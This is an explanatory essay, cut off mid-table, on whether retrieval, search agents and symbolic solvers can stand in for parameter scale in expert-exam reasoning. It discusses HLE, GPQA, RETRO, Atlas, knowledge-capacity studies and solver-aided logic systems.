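# Can retrieval and tools stand in for model size in logical reasoning, and what would gains on expert exams show?

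## The claim, the exams and the agents

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numerical weights that developers adjust during training to fit its predictions to the training text. The number of parameters, or parameter scale, is the usual measure of a model's size, and it ranges from under a billion in models that fit on a phone to about a trillion in the largest. A larger model generally recalls more facts and solves harder problems than a smaller one of the same generation, but it costs more to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion.

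Some researchers think that much of a larger model's extra size is used to store facts, which a smaller model could look up instead. They therefore expect a small model with good search and a few other tools to reason about as well as a much larger one. As evidence, they usually cite a small system's high score on exams that experts wrote to be hard, above all Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA. Whether such a score supports their view depends partly on how the examiners chose the questions and partly on which claim is meant, since at least four claims share the same name.

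### Retrieval, tools and the search agent

Without outside help, a model can draw only on the knowledge stored in its weights, called its parametric knowledge. Its closed-book score is its score with every tool switched off. Retrieval means fetching text from a document collection or the web and adding it to the model's input alongside the question. The weights don't change, and the model processes the fetched text just as it processes the question. Search is one of several tools that developers connect to models, and another common one is an interpreter that runs Python code and returns the result.

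In early systems, software automatically compared the question with the collection, fetched the closest passages and gave them to the model. In a search agent, the model directs the search. It writes out some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, such as a search query. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the request, runs the search and appends the results to the model's input. The model may then open one of the pages, search again in different words, or write a final answer, which ends the loop. The harness also sets limits, such as a maximum number of searches. If the harness cannot parse a request, it fetches nothing, which is one reason the NVIDIA researchers favour small models trained on a single format.

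One of the sample questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in hummingbirds. The bone lies on each side of the body, within the attachment of a tail muscle that the question names as the depressor caudae. In an invented example, an agent's model might have no reliable figure for the tendons, so it searches for the muscle's name together with "hummingbird" and "sesamoid", the term for this type of bone. Most of the results are general pages on bird anatomy, but one is the abstract of a dissection study. The model opens the study and finds a description of the bone but nothing on what attaches to it, so it searches again for the tendons of the hummingbird tail. A second document lists them. The model matches the two descriptions, counts the pairs and gives a number.

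Nearly all the difficulty in that run is in finding the documents. The final inference is simple, though a model would still get it wrong if it counted a left and a right tendon as two pairs.

### How the examiners chose their questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, built HLE because older tests had become too easy for the leading models, which scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract them.

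Each contributor supplied a question, its answer and a full explanation. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the organisers then selected the questions. Before any reviewer saw a question, the submission system tested it on several of the strongest models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees worked with the contributors to refine these into some 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers approved the 2,500 questions of the public exam. The organisers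 also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public one.

About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, such as a number or a name, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About 14% of the questions include an image, and developers test text-only models on the other 2,158.

The organisers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to grade responses. It receives the question, the response and the official answer, extracts the response's final answer and decides whether it matches the official one. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction, and small numerical differences. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so any mistakes in the answer key affect the scores. The organisers' own audit estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%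 for the public set.

The model filter makes the difference between model sizes look smaller than it would on an unfiltered exam. It removed most of the questions that the strongest models of the time could answer, which is partly why GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. When the large models of that generation score so close to zero, a small model cannot trail them by much. The organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

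They also required contributors' questions to be "non-searchable", so that a model could not succeed by memory or simple retrieval. The exam is supposed to measure expert knowledge and reasoning, but if the answer is on a web page, a correct response mainly shows that the search engine works. After the release, they used search models from OpenAI and Perplexity to flag each question that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it. They then went through the flagged questions by hand and removed those that a web search easily answered.

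That audit removed some of the questions on which search helped. The remaining set is therefore biased against a light search tool of 2025, which makes a gain from such a tool somewhat more impressive. The audit protects much less against an agent that searches fifty times and reads whole papers, because the standard was only that nobody could find the answer quickly. The rules also allow highly specific facts, including trivia and local customs, as well as "non-trivial syntheses of published information". So a fair number of HLE questions may have their ingredients on the web, scattered over several documents, which is the kind of problem developers build search agents to handle.

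GPQA tested its questions on people, where HLE had used models. David Rein and colleagues, who presented it in 2024 as a "Google-proof" test, had specialists with or studying for doctorates write 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average, got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most published scores use the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that the specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. Multiple choice needs no judge model, but any system can score about 25% by guessing, and a search that only rules out two of the four options raises the expected score on a question to 50%. "Google-proof" describes only how capable outsiders did in about half an hour per question, and an agent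 whose weights already hold some graduate chemistry is in a different position.

### From RETRO to the "cognitive core"

The idea of replacing size with retrieval is older than search agents. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, observed that a larger model benefits both from doing more computation and from memorising more of its training text. They tried to separate the two. Their model, RETRO, cuts a text into chunks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database of nearly two trillion tokens, then uses them and the text that followed them to help predict the next chunk.

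RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most of the test sets in the Pile, a large and varied collection of writing. After further training on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, it answered 45.5% correctly, against 30.4% for a model of about the same size without retrieval. However, retrieval brought no improvement on the Pile's mathematics subset, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the fetched passages were not helpful there.

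In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) at Meta applied the idea to question answering with few training examples. Their model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, against 39.6% for Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion and no retrieval. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Atlas trained on its 64 examples while PaLM only had examples in its prompt. On MMLU, a result that gets less attention, Atlas scored 47.9% with five examples per subject, while Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval, scored 67.5%. With retrieval, Atlas beat a model about fifty times larger on factual questions but did not match one about six times larger on an exam.

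The modern version of the claim dates from 2025, when a forum essay, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, predicted models that are weaker on knowledge and relatively stronger at reasoning, with tools supplying the rest. A few weeks later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the idea its usual name, "cognitive core". He described a race to build one, a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*.

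In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy said he would like models to have less memory, so that they have to look things up and keep only the methods of thinking. He guessed that a billion parameters might suffice, and described what talking to such a model could be like in twenty years. He conceded that the model would still need a basic curriculum of knowledge, since a model that looks up everything cannot think in its head. He also conceded that developers would probably produce it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a much better model.

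The first concession is close to the main objection. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that people learn techniques of reasoning from concrete examples, and suspects that a model without the examples might lack the techniques too. He adds that good reasoning may need broad abstractions that a small model has no room for. Goedecke would like the idea to work, partly because he fears that a few laboratories will own all the capable models, but he doubts that reasoning can be cleanly separated from facts.

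The NVIDIA paper is much more modest than the hypothesis above, though people often cite it as a statement of the same idea. The researchers mainly claim that small models (roughly those under 10 billion parameters) are powerful enough for the repetitive "errands" that make up most of an agent's work, and that they suit this work better and cost less. For tasks that need general reasoning, they recommend calling on a large model sparingly. They do cite RETRO and Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by calling outside services, as evidence that small models can catch up. A survey from later that year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also makes small models the default for agents and reserves large ones for the hardest cases. Its first example of a hard case is complex multi-hop reasoning (answering questions that take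 several linked steps), the ability that a small agent's exam score supposedly demonstrates.

### Four claims under one name

A little notation keeps these positions apart. Let S(p, t) be the score of a model with p parameters on a given exam, where t is "on" if the model has tools and "off" if it has none. The exam, the grading and, when tools are on, the harness stay the same throughout. The tool gain at size p is

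G(p) = S(p, on) − S(p, off).

For a small model s and a large model L, the size gap is

D(t) = S(L, t) − S(s, t),

with both models in the same condition t. The four claims are then:

- (a) Tools raise a small model's score: G(s) > 0.
- (b) A small model with tools equals a larger one without: S(s, on) ≥ S(L, off). This is the same as G(s) ≥ D(off), so the tool gain has to cover the closed-book size gap.
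- (c) Tools shrink the size gap when both models have them: D(on) < D(off). Rearranged, this becomes G(s) > G(L), which means that tools help the small model more than the large one.
- (d) The gain comes from better inference and not only from more facts. No inequality between total scores expresses this.

Atlas shows how much the claims can differ within one experiment. Izacard and colleagues trained models of three sizes on a large set of exam-style questions, with and without retrieval, and tested them on MMLU. The scores without retrieval come from T5, the model family they built Atlas on, so the comparison is with matched models that never had a retriever.

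| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 42.4% | 56.3% | 13.9 |
| 3 billion | 50.4% | 59.9% | 9.5 |
| 11 billion | 54.0% | 65.8% | 11.8 |

Claim (a) holds at every size. Claim (b) also holds, since the smallest model with retrieval beats a model fourteen times its size without it. Whether claim (c) holds depends on which two models are compared. Retrieval narrows the gap between the smallest and largest models from 11.6 points to 9.5, but it widens the gap between the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models from 3.6 to 5.9, because the larger one gained more from it. RETRO's gain in text prediction stayed about constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, so (b) could hold for RETRO while the gap between sizes barely changed.

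Testing claim (d) requires looking at individual questions. Izacard and colleagues read the passages that Atlas had retrieved for 50 questions it answered correctly. In 26% of cases a passage explicitly stated everything needed. In another 44% the passages held useful background, in 28% they held nothing obviously helpful, and in one case the passage contained the question together with its answer. Supplied facts probably explain a good part of the gain on MMLU. Gains on a different kind of question would be better evidence for (d). One HLE sample describes a random process on a graph and asks for which classes of graph it always settles into a uniform distribution. A search may turn up relevant theorems, but the agent still has to apply them. An agent that improves on questions like this one can get the same total score as an agent that improves on questions like the one about hummingbird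 tendons.

Of the four claims, only (c) is about substitution in the economist's sense, where having one thing reduces what the other adds. Claim (b) matters to someone who can afford only the small model, but it compares a small model that has a library with a large one that does not, and whoever runs the large model can give it the library too. The degree of substitution is the share of the gap that tools close, 1 − D(on)/D(off). For the smallest and largest Atlas models it is 18%, so most of the advantage of size remains. On exams where the large model nears full marks, the gap also shrinks because that model has no room left to gain, so a smaller gap there is weaker evidence of substitution.

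If the claim is about logical reasoning, both (c) and (d) have to hold. Suppose tools closed the whole gap on HLE, but all the gains came from questions like the one about the hummingbird. Retrieval would then have replaced stored facts, and model size might matter as much as before for the question about the graph.

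## What retrieval can replace in a model and what stays in the weights

The hummingbird question is nearly all lookup, and the graph question is mostly inference. Most expert questions mix the two. To judge what retrieval could take over, we can list what a solver needs to answer a question and check which items a search could supply.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge from reasoning by how much the available information must be transformed to reach the answer. Recalling or finding a fact takes little or no transformation, while reasoning composes or transforms information through steps such as calculation, comparison and inference. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) similarly divides a model's parameters into shares for specific facts, procedures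 and language itself.

Three ingredients are enough to classify a question: facts, methods and inferences. A fact is specific to one thing, and a solver cannot work it out from other knowledge. A method is a procedure that applies to many questions. An inference is a step that depends on the details of the particular question, including the results of earlier steps.

### Sorting one question

Here is an invented question in the style of these exams. A sealed tube holds one gram of freshly purified radium-226. What volume of helium, at standard temperature and pressure, will collect in a year if all of it escapes from the solid?

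Radium decays by emitting alpha particles, each of which picks up two electrons and becomes a helium atom. A gram of radium-226 contains about 2.7 × 10²¹ atoms and has a half-life of 1,600 years, so about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ atoms decay in the first year. Each becomes radon-222, which decays within days to lead-210, emitting three more alpha particles. Lead-210 has a half-life of 22 years, so the chain practically stops there within the year, before a fifth alpha particle is emitted. Four helium atoms per decayed radium atom make 4.6 × 10¹⁸ atoms, or about 0.17 cubic centimetres. A solver who counts only the radium decay gets 0.04, and one who follows the chain to its stable end gets 0.21.

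| What the solver needs | Kind | Could a search supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Half-lives and decay types of radium-226 and its descendants | Fact | Yes, from a table of isotopes |
| Alpha particles become helium | Fact | Yes, but the question makes little sense without it |
| The law of exponential decay, and the conversion from atoms to gas volume | Method | A textbook page describes both, but the solver must see that they apply and carry them out |
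| Lead-210 lasts too long to matter within a year, so the count is four | Inference | Only if someone has published this step |
| The final calculation | Inference | No, though a program can do the arithmetic |

What retrieval can replace depends partly on what people have already written down. Physicists measured how much helium radium produces early in the twentieth century, so a search could happen to return a figure close to the answer, and the model could look it up instead of working it out.

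### How many facts fit in the weights

The case for retrieval is strongest for facts, because researchers can measure how storing them uses a model's parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each fact linked a name to the value of an attribute, such as a birth date. Because they drew the values at random, they could calculate how much information the facts contained. A birth date with 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits to specify. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must store to recall the facts as accurately as it did, and divided that by its number of parameters.

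The result was about 2 bits per parameter, and it held across model sizes, shapes and kinds of data. The models could also use the facts flexibly, for example to answer direct questions. But reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and the figure fell under less favourable conditions. For models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the measured rates give these capacities, in billions of bits:

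| Training condition | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 16 | 140 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 5.6 | 49 |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 8 | 70 |
| 100 exposures, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The top row equals 2 gigabytes for the smaller model and 17.5 for the larger. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold all of it at the top row's capacity, but even the 70-billion-parameter model could hold only a quarter at the bottom row's. Rare facts in web text are probably closer to the bottom row, since they appear seldom in the training data and among a lot of junk. Part of that loss is avoidable. When the researchers put a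 marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, the loss from junk shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

These facts are synthetic, so the constant may not carry over to real models, but tests of real models give the proportionality some support. Li asked models of known size 1,400 factual questions, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the harder ones ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for a computer scientist's subfield and one piece of their work. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On that trend, a 70-billion-parameter model should score about 15 points above an 8-billion-parameter one.

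A model's score can rise by equal steps for each tenfold increase in size, even though its storage grows in proportion to size, because the web mentions a few things very often and a huge number of things rarely. Each tier of more obscure facts contains many more facts than the one before, so a model needs far more storage to move up one tier. Most of the difference between small and medium-sized models comes from the third and fourth tiers, since they score similarly on the easiest questions and nearly all models fail the hardest.

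Li also checked whether newer models store facts more efficiently. On reasoning tests, steadily smaller models have reached the same performance, with capability per parameter doubling about every three and a half months by one estimate. If factual recall had followed that trend, recall scores at a fixed model size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some of the best evidence that facts and procedures place different demands on parameters.

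The method is much too coarse to determine an individual model's size. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Looking facts up instead

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that a model which looks facts up escapes this limit. They start with a counting argument for models that memorise. Suppose a model has P parameters of b bits each. Then its weights can take at most 2^(bP) different settings. Now suppose there are N names, and that attribute a (birthplace, say) has V_a possible values. To be able to memorise any possible assignment of values to names, the model needs a different setting of its weights for each assignment.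 Counting the assignments and taking logarithms gives

P ≥ (N / b) × Σ_a log₂ V_a

so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiment, each invented person had four attributes with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, which comes to about 31 bits per person, or 8 bits per fact. Small models trained to memorise these facts needed roughly eight more parameters for each additional fact, or about one bit per parameter.

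A model with a database only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, start a query for that attribute, copy the name from the question into the query, and copy the returned value into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can do this with at most eight layers. The number of parameters it needs grows no faster than the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of names or values. For the radium question, this means that a model that can look up "half-life" for one isotope can look it up for all of them.

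The proof makes strong assumptions: every question follows a fixed template, the database contains every fact, and a correctly formatted query always returns the right value. Web search meets few of these conditions, since an agent has to choose its own wording and the results may be long, irrelevant or wrong. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them. The researchers note that they studied only factual recall from structured databases.

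Their experiments suggest that training can find such weights in simple cases. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models with a database memorised the facts and failed on databases they hadn't seen. With more facts, they learned the general query format, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing. The researchers also taught between 500 and 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smallest, worse at choosing sensible endings for sentences, while learning to look the facts up left this ability almost intact.

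Developers can also train a model to look up facts from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, annotated Wikipedia text with database lookups and excluded the returned values from the training objective, so that training did not reward memorising them. When their 382-million-parameter model wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for a matched model without lookups and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On a test of completing factual statements, the gain from lookups was only about 6 points. The models with lookups did as well as those without on five tests of language understanding, but none of these tests required expert reasoning.

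### Methods come from pretraining

A search can return a page on the decay law, but applying the law takes a skill that models appear to learn by seeing many worked examples. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigates where this skill comes from. It uses a statistical technique to estimate how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. The study covered two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used 5 million training documents and 80 questions, half factual and half simple mathematics.

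For factual questions, the influential documents differed from question to question. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to mathematical questions. A document that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, and the top documents often demonstrated the procedure in formulas or code. Individual documents also influenced the reasoning less than the factual answers.

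This explains why methods can take little space to store, since one procedure serves many questions. But the mathematics was at school level, and the study sampled only a small part of the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), a later study, supports the general idea. It reports that training on the output of simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improve depends on the algorithm. A small model may therefore reason well in the areas its training covered and poorly elsewhere, even when retrieval supplies the right textbook page.

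### Does inference need size?

Retrieval does not change the weights, so the same network still has to draw any inferences from the fetched pages. In the radium example, the table of isotopes may list all five alpha particles between radium and stable lead, but the model still has to compare the half-life of lead-210 with one year and leave out the fifth.

Written-out reasoning adds computation. A transformer produces one token for each pass through its layers. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in every later pass, so a long chain of inference becomes a series of short steps. Without written steps, the whole chain has to fit into a single pass. In the experiments of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models reasoning without written steps needed more layers and far more training data as the number of linked facts increased. A 12-layer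 model needed five times as much data to link three facts as to link two, and twenty times as much to link four.

A small model can make up for some of its missing depth by writing out more reasoning, but this doesn't usually produce facts that its weights lack. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The instructions raised the reasoning scores of 14 models but the knowledge scores of only 9, and the overall change in knowledge scores was not statistically significant.

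Multiple-choice scores may partly reflect something simpler than reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and written reasoning only partly prevented the drop. The models had partly been relying on seeing the right answer in the list. This is a reason to be careful with scores on GPQA in its usual four-option format.

The best evidence that a small model can reason well comes from competition mathematics. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that scored 76.4% on 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller model still trailed larger ones on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as had its 1.5-billion-parameter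 predecessor, described in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a small core, while broad knowledge requires many parameters.

The "cognitive core" idea predicts this pattern, but the pattern has two weaknesses as evidence. First, competition problems require few obscure facts and come in familiar types, which suits a model with a small store of well-practised methods. Second, the model was trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so the result suggests that 3 billion parameters can hold the skill once a larger model has produced examples of it.

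Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, knowledge scores rose with size more consistently than reasoning scores did. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the largest model scored much higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. Models of different sizes also differ in training data and other respects, so the researchers don't claim that size caused the differences in scores.

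Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicted factual recall better than the number in use. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse for linking pieces of information within a given text. Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion at a time, performed like a model of about 12 billion. This is one model on synthetic tests. If the result holds more widely, logical inference depends on the amount of computation per token, which is also a kind of size, though a less expensive one than storage for facts.

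Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, come closest to separating missing knowledge from unreliable execution within single questions. They interrupted eight models with up to 14 billion parameters partway through problems from mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, without its answer options, and sampled several continuations from that point. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they classed the difficulty as an "execution bottleneck", since the model could solve the problem, but not reliably. If none did, they classed it as a "knowledge bottleneck".

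At knowledge bottlenecks, a relevant hint from a much stronger model helped a lot. Prompts such as "Wait, is that correct?" helped a little, and a hint from an unrelated problem did almost nothing. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics, which fits VibeThinker's results. Larger models generally gained more from the hints than smaller ones. If retrieved text works like these hints, retrieval would widen the gap between small and large models on such problems, contrary to claim (c).

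The gains from the hints are probably larger than a search for facts would bring, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote each hint for the particular problem and only had to avoid giving away the answer. For the radium question, it could have included the inference that the decay chain stalls at lead-210, which isn't a fact found in a table.

### What training with retrieval does to a model

If looking things up frees parameters, a model that always had retrieval during training should be better at something else. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) tested this with matched pairs of models of about 9, 28 and 98 million parameters. All learned to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text, but one model in each pair also received a paraphrase of the complete passage, which acted as a perfect search result. The researchers then removed this second input, replaced the connection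 with a simple layer, and tested the models on their own. In each cell, the standard model's score comes first and the retrieval-trained model's second.

| Test | 9 million | 28 million | 98 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 39.2 / 23.4 | 47.4 / 36.3 | 53.6 / 41.5 |
| Recovering sentence structure from the model's attention | 45.5 / 49.2 | 49.7 / 50.4 | 48.0 / 51.8 |
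| Preferring grammatical sentences (BLiMP) | 73.4 / 73.3 | 78.6 / 78.8 | 82.9 / 83.2 |
| Following a long passage (LAMBADA) | 25.3 / 19.3 | 35.1 / 26.2 | 46.0 / 37.5 |
| Mixed language understanding (GLUE) | 75.2 / 76.0 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 82.2 / 81.2 |

The retrieval-trained models lost a lot of factual knowledge. The largest recalled about as many facts as a standard model less than a tenth its size, but its grammar was about as good as that of standard models its own size. This is good evidence that factual knowledge and language skills can be separated in the weights. The models' gains were small and mostly in syntax.

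The loss on long passages is more worrying for anyone who wants a small reasoning core. Samuel and colleagues think the models learned to take the wider context from the paraphrase because it was more reliable than the text with gaps. When they restored the retrieval input, performance on long passages improved. Zhao and colleagues, who removed only specific values such as names and dates, found no such loss. So it seems to matter how much of the text a developer hands over to retrieval.

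The study's findings are hard to generalize. Its models are tiny, fill in missing words instead of generating text, and learned from only about 400 million words of Wikipedia. The researchers warn that the pattern could change in models with billions of parameters. They also tested grammar and comprehension but not logic or multi-step problem solving, so the study doesn't show whether the freed capacity would go to reasoning.

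### Knowing what to look for

An old objection to replacing knowledge with search is that it is circular, since a person has to know something about a subject to search it well. Someone who has never heard of decay chains would not think to look up the half-life of lead-210, and might answer 0.04 without noticing anything missing. *Evolve* (2026), a system built around models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, addresses part of this problem by supplying reference text with every factual question instead of letting the model decide when to look things up. The paper argues that small models judge the limits of their own knowledge badly, and that this judgement improves with size. Supplying text every time settles when to search, but a person or a model still has to work out what to search for.

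The strongest reply is that searching well requires much less knowledge than answering. In the theorem of Houliston and colleagues, the model has to know what kinds of question can be asked, but the model's size doesn't depend on the number of answers. A model for chemists would need to know that isotopes have half-lives and decay products, which is much less to store than the data for every isotope. A page about radium is also likely to mention radon and lead-210, which the model could use in its next query, though whether agents actually get their queries this way is a separate question.

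Lee and colleagues also found that training can improve how a small model asks for help. They trained Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to reason first and ask larger models questions when it got stuck. The larger models saw only these questions, not the problem itself, and the software rejected questions that copied too much of the problem's wording. The small model therefore had to work out what it was missing. On 1,158 hard problems, the share it solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, above the 41.6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. It also did better than a version that retrieved documents.

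That result only partly answers the objection. The helpers were DeepSeek models far larger than the model that queried them, and they could supply a method or a piece of inference as easily as a fact. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 16.9%, barely more than the 15.3% that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved. The list of question types also grows with every field an exam covers. A model for HLE would need some outline of number theory, bird anatomy and many other subjects, which would be a large version of Karpathy's basic curriculum. None of these studies measures how many parameters such an outline takes, and that number largely determines how small the core could be.

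## Handing the deduction to a solver or to code

A search cannot return an inference that nobody has written down, but other software can sometimes work it out. The model restates the problem in a formal language, and a conventional program does the deduction. A theorem prover checks whether a conclusion follows from premises, a constraint solver finds values that satisfy given conditions, and an interpreter runs a calculation. These programs follow exact rules, so they don't make logical or arithmetic slips, and they work equally well for small and large models.

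### One puzzle from clues to answer

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, illustrate their test of logical reasoning with a puzzle about three neighbours. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each has a different drink (milk, tea or water) and a different hobby (cooking, gardening or photography). To translate the puzzle for a constraint solver, a model can treat every name, drink and hobby as a variable whose value is a house number. The six clues, slightly reworded, then become:

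| Clue | Encoding |
|---|---|
| 1. Arnold does not live in the first house. | Arnold ≠ 1 |
| 2. Eric drinks milk. | Eric = milk |
| 3. The photographer does not live in the first house. | photography ≠ 1 |
| 4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. | cooking + 1 = milk |
| 5. Arnold drinks water. | Arnold = water |
| 6. The milk drinker does not live in the second house. | milk ≠ 2 |

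The model also has to encode the rule that no two names share a house, and the same for drinks and hobbies. None of this requires deduction, since the model can translate each clue separately.

Before the clues, 216 arrangements are possible. The solver eliminates values that break a constraint. Clue 4 puts someone to the left of the milk drinker, which excludes house 1, and clue 6 excludes house 2. So the milk is in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Eric lives with the milk in house 3, Arnold has to take house 2 because clue 1 bars him from house 1, and Peter gets house 1. In harder puzzles, elimination alone may not settle everything, so the solver guesses a value and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. Here it returns a single arrangement:

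| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

If the translation is faulty, the solver may return an error instead. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three signals: the formulas may fail to run, for example because of a syntax error; they may contradict each other, so nothing satisfies them all; or they may allow more than one answer. In this puzzle, a model that wrote "Eric = water" for clue 5 would get no solution, because Eric already has the milk. A model that read clue 4 backwards, as "milk + 1 = cooking", would get two solutions.

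The harness then sends the message back to the model, which revises its formulas and tries again, up to some limit. Because the puzzle is designed to have exactly one solution, a contradiction or multiple answers means the formulas are wrong. *EMMA* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes advice to treat a first report of "infeasible" as a bug in the encoding and never to fix it by dropping a clue. Once the solver returns a single solution, the model or a simple script puts it into the form the question asked for.

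### A mistranslated clue

If the model drops the "not" from clue 1 and writes "Arnold = 1", the formulas still run and still have exactly one solution. Arnold is now in house 1 with the water and Peter is in house 2 with the tea, while Eric and all the hobbies stay where they were. Four of the nine entries are wrong, but the solver gives no error, so the harness doesn't request a repair.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, describe a case in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote a constraint the wrong way round. They also tested GPT-3.5 on FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems in everyday language, and sent it error messages so it could repair its translations. The share that ran rose from 66.7% to 84.3%, but accuracy among those that ran rose only from 61.8% to 64.3%. An error message helps a model write valid formulas but doesn't show whether they match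 the text.

The share of mistranslations that go unnoticed depends on the type of problem. Ye and colleagues tested their system on school mathematics problems that involve systems of equations. It answered 69.4% correctly, the solver raised one of its three signals on 10.0%, and the remaining 20.6% received a wrong answer with no warning. About two thirds of the failures therefore went unnoticed, compared with about a quarter on puzzles about family relationships.

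### The systems of 2023

Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC established the method within a few months of each other. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a theorem prover and took a majority vote over ten translations of each problem. The table compares each system with the same model reasoning step by step in words.

| System and model | Test | In words | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-3.5 | Ordering objects (LogicalDeduction) | 48.3% | 62.0% |
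| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Ordering objects (LogicalDeduction) | 75.3% | 87.6% |
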